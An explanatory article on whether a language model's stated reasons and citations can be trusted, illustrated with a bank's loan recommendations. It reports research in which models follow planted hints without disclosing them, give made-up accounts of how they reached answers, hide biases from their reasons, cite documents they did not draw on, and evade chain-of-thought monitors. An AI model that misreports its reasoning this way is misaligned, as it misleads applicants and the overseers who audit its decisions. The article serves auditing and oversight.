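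Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledization*, argue for keeping records for each claim. They distinguish a source that is merely available from one that supports the claim, and insist that a single confidence score can't express the difference. For example, a bank's file may contain a payslip even though the income figure in the recommendation came from last year's application. Jiao and colleagues would record separately how strongly the evidence supports the claim, which source deserves the credit, and which steps the information passed through. Their controlled experiments supported these distinctions, but their studies with natural data did not show that the approach works in practice. One obstacle was that the datasets of sensor readings they examined didn't record which source actually supported which claim, so they couldn't check the system's answers.

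## Can a language model's stated reasons and citations be relied on?

Suppose a recommendation reads "Refuse: the applicant earns only £2,000 a month, according to the payslip." The loan officer needs to know whether the payslip gives that figure, and whether the system recommended refusal because of the applicant's low income. If a language model wrote the recommendation, it generated the reason and the citation the same way it generated the verdict.

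A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Reasons written before the answer, known as a *chain of thought*, can therefore influence it. But if the model writes "Refuse" first and a justification afterwards, the justification can't have influenced the verdict. It may still be accurate, but nothing in the procedure ensures that.

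Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a false account of this second kind. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59, its internal activity showed that it relied partly on something like a memorised table of rough sums. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, the method taught in school. That method also gives the right sum, so the description looked sensible.

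A language model can give reasons before its answer in two ways. A user can ask an ordinary model to think step by step, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering, usually in a text separate from the answer. Some providers show users only a summary of this reasoning.

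### Planting a hint

To find out whether stated reasons include what influenced an answer, researchers usually plant the influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model didn't choose the first time. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual scoring, which counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer:

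$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

A bank could run the same test by adding a branch manager's note, "I would refuse this one", to 1,000 applications. If 200 recommendations change to a refusal and the model's reasons mention the note in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 800 unchanged recommendations, so it doesn't show how often such notes change the model's recommendations.

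In Anthropic's 2025 results, as reported by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the hint for a trigonometry problem was "the answer is 4", and the model invented several steps of arithmetic that ended in 4.

These percentages depend heavily on how the responses are classified. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 switches by 12 models with downloadable weights. A search for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models for the cases the search missed raised it to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which gave 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, the last two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%. Both are far above Anthropic's 39%, but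 the prompts and model versions also differed.

The gap was widest for hints about a professor's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't treat the opinion as a reason. An applicant would surely want the stricter standard, because a letter that mentions the manager's note in passing but gives their income as the reason hasn't disclosed why the bank refused.

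Where the model mentions the hint matters too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the separate reasoning with the answer that a user would see, in 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint:

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
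| In neither | 11.8% |

More than half the time, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the reasoning mentioned. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. The exact figures are doubtful because Young searched for single words such as "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of tokens long.

Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families on 60 questions each. The study compared how often a model chose the wrong answer without mentioning the hint with how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, the first rate exceeded the second by between 3 percentage points (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) and 38 (GPT-5.5). The models that followed hints most often weren't the ones that most often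 failed to mention them. A bank should therefore measure both how often a model follows hints and how often it mentions the ones it follows, because a model that rarely follows hints but never mentions them causes different problems from one that often follows them and mentions them.

A model's reasoning can be unfaithful even when researchers have not planted anything to influence it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for characteristics that changed models' decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions but went unmentioned in their reasons. In hiring, five of seven models favoured female candidates without mentioning gender in their reasons. The shifts were typically 3% to 5%, too small to notice in any one decision, but a shift of three percentage points would change 30,000 decisions a year at a lender with a million annual applications. *Would this change your answer?* (2026)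 changed ordinary prompts and checked whether the answers changed, and also found reasoning that omitted important parts of a decision.

### The case against treating reasoning as an explanation

Barez and colleagues think a faithful chain of thought has to meet three conditions. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must include everything relevant that influenced the answer. The first condition fails when, for example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so its correct answer doesn't follow from the written steps. The second fails when deleting a step or replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer. Hint tests show failures of the third.

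They suspect this happens because a network computes many things in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes, while a written argument can follow only one. To work out $\sqrt{144}$, for example, it might recall the answer and calculate it at the same time. Removing the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its written reasoning would then not change the answer. If this is right, better training could reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

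Yet many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as a way to see how the model works. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

Studies of medical models give some reason to doubt their stated reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) made clinically meaningful changes to exam questions and gave them to 14 models. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians judged it still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. But a doctor would expect the reasoning to reflect a changed symptom even if the diagnosis stands. Corrupting the reasoning also left the models' accuracy about the same. *A rubric landscape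 for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes another clinical study, in which only about one reasoning step in ten affected the prediction by itself.

### When the written steps do the work

Zaman and Srivastava reply that an explanation can leave something out and still be faithful in what it includes. Any short account of a huge calculation is incomplete, so omitting a hint doesn't prove that the rest is made up. In some of their tests, the reasoning never mentioned the hint, but replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots still changed the answer. The text therefore affected the answer, and part of the hint's influence may have passed through it.

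The researchers also generated many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one small Google model but below 50% for two others. No explanation mentioned hints in hidden data or in the layout of earlier examples, however many the researchers generated. A result near 90% is possible even if each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, because $1 - 0.87^{16}$ is about 89%. An auditor can generate and read all 16 explanations, but an applicant gets only one, which at that rate would usually not mention the professor.

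A stronger reply concerns tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the independent evaluator METR gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, together with a clue to the answer, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues were as plain as Anthropic's, while others took several steps to decipher. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated to use without written steps. METR found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

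That result depends on METR's relaxed definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and a model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream, then calculates 23, it counts as faithful. The calculation is visible, so someone monitoring the model could work out what happened. But if a bank's system explained a refusal this way, the stated reason would still be false.

METR's automatic detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. If one run in 100 used a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 99 of 10,000 runs and wrongly flag about 376, so an auditor would have to check each flagged run by other means.

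Dhoot's results fit the same pattern. When the hint was a small sum that the model had to work out, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it rose by at most five percentage points, even for models that often hid their use of simple hints. The experiment doesn't show whether the models were more open about complicated hints or just less inclined to use them.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They took correct chains of thought from a small Google model, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school mathematics, where the model was right 86.5% of the time without interference, the planted error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. The figure was 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The answer depended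 more on the text when the task was harder for the model. However, a planted error that changes nothing doesn't prove that the answer was independent of the text, since a good reasoner would also notice a mistake and correct it.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which people or programs monitoring such reasoning couldn't detect what they were looking for.

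Simple hints matter most in decision support. A manager's opinion, an applicant's name or a figure at the top of the file can sway a model without any written steps, so these influences are the easiest to omit from its stated reasons. Long reasoning is more likely to show how a model combined six months of bank statements than whether it was prejudiced. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers value even unfaithful reasons because a doctor, for example, can check the argument against a textbook.

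### Three questions about a citation

Many systems search a collection of documents, put the best matches into the model's input, and have the model write an answer with citations, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tax documents, warns that developers mostly design these systems to give relevant, fluent answers rather than auditable ones. Many also answer even when the search has found little.

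Citations make an answer easier to check, but a reader can ask three different questions about them:

- Does the cited passage support the claim?
- Did the passage influence what the model wrote?
- Did the system overlook or leave out passages that contradict the claim?

The first question is about the documents, so a person can answer it by reading them. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) distinguishes two ways a citation can fail. It may lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim, or it may support only half of a sentence. For instance, "Profits fell by 8% because of fuel costs" may cite a results table that contains the 8% figure but doesn't mention fuel.

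*MedAgent-R1* (2026) found that when three small models answered medical questions using ordinary retrieval, between 17.7% and 20.5% of their claims had either no citation or citations that didn't support them. If a fifth of claims fail and the failures are independent, an answer with five claims has only a one-in-three chance of being fully supported. A model trained with rewards only for correct final answers did worse, at 31.8%. It had learned to put numbered references in the right places while filling in claims from memory. These models are small, so the rates may not apply to the largest current ones, but the results show that a system can get better at finding answers without getting better at citing evidence.

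*MedAgent-R1* calls its measure "citation faithfulness", although it only tests whether the cited document supports the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses the same term for whether the document causally influenced the statement. A model can write something it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees. The citation then misrepresents where the claim came from, even though the claim is true and the document supports it. A reader can't detect this by reading the document.

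An answer can omit a contrary passage either because the search never found it or because the model received it and did not mention it. *Arabic Financial NLP* therefore recommends testing retrieval and writing separately. A question about a fall in profits may need the results table, the management's explanation and a footnote that defines the comparison, so a search that returns only the sentence containing "profit" has failed before the model writes anything.

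When a model receives conflicting sources, it may prefer one for a poor reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave more weight to sources whose wording sounded methodologically careful, but hardly reacted when a source's statistics were impossible. Turning on the models' reasoning didn't help. If a system chooses a formal report over a handwritten letter, an officer shouldn't assume that it checked the report's numbers.

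### Removing passages to measure their influence

ContextCite, a method that researchers at MIT published in 2024, addresses the second question by applying LIME's approach to the passages or sentences in the model's input. After each random removal, it calculates how likely the model would be to write the same statement, and after a few dozen rounds it fits a simple model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \;\approx\; b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

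Here $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and $p(v)$ is the probability of the statement given the remaining passages. The weight $w_i$ is the estimated influence of passage $i$, and $b$ is the starting level with every passage removed. The fitting procedure favours weights of exactly zero, because most statements depend on only a few passages.

Suppose the bank's file contains a badly scanned payslip and last year's application, both of which give the applicant's income as £2,000. The system cites the payslip.

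| Payslip | Last year's application | Probability of writing "£2,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.9 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.9 |
| Kept | Removed | 0.1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.1 |

The application gets a weight of 4.4 and the payslip gets zero. The cited payslip supports the claim, but the model took the income figure from the application. This does no harm to this applicant, but if the next one has had a raise since last year, the system may state the old income and cite a payslip that shows the new one.

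Like Shapley values, these weights can split credit between two redundant documents even if removing only one would not change the output. A high weight also doesn't show that a passage supports the claim, because the model may have misread the passage.

The method can help with contrary passages too. A negative weight means that a passage made the statement less likely, so a strongly negative weight on an uncited document suggests that contrary evidence affected the model's output without being disclosed to the reader. A weight near zero suggests that the document had no effect. A reasoning model's written reasoning may already contain "£2,000". If that reasoning stays in the input, removing the application may make no difference, because the model can copy the figure from its own text. The auditor should have the model generate its reasoning again after each removal, which takes longer.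 The standard method also requires the model's probabilities, which some providers don't supply.

### What to check and what to log

A loan officer can open each citation that matters to the decision and check whether the passage supports the whole sentence. They should also look through the file for relevant documents that the answer doesn't cite. Neither check requires knowing how the model works. Convincing reasons are a poor guide to whether the answer is right, since Marusich and colleagues found that written explanations also made people rely more on wrong predictions.

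If the officer can run the system again, they can delete or change the fact it presented as decisive and see whether the recommendation changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests clinical models this way by removing text. If the recommendation is still "Refuse" after the officer raises the income to £6,000, low income wasn't the whole reason, though another problem in the file may be enough to explain the refusal. Asking the model whether income was decisive only produces another justification after the fact.

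An auditor needs records that go beyond the answer and the general details of the model's version and settings:

| What to store | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full reasoning, or a note that the provider supplied only a summary | Look for influences that the answer leaves out |
| Every passage the search returned, marked to show which ones the model received | Tell a failed search from an omission by the model |
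| The exact text behind each citation, linked to the claim | Check support even if someone later edits the document |
| The result of each check: supported, contradicted or unresolved | Find claims that nobody has verified |
| The results of hint and removal tests, with the method of counting | Compare versions of the system on the same terms |

The "unresolved" label follows a recommendation from Jiao and colleagues that a system should not treat a claim as rejected just because no sound check was available. Otherwise, the system could take a missing payslip as evidence of a low income.

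The bank can also run its own hint test before it uses the system, adding notes, names and addresses like those in its files. It should record how often each addition changes the recommendation and how often the stated reasons mention it. If a manager's opinion changes decisions and shouldn't, removing the note before the model reads the file is safer than asking the model to disclose the influence.
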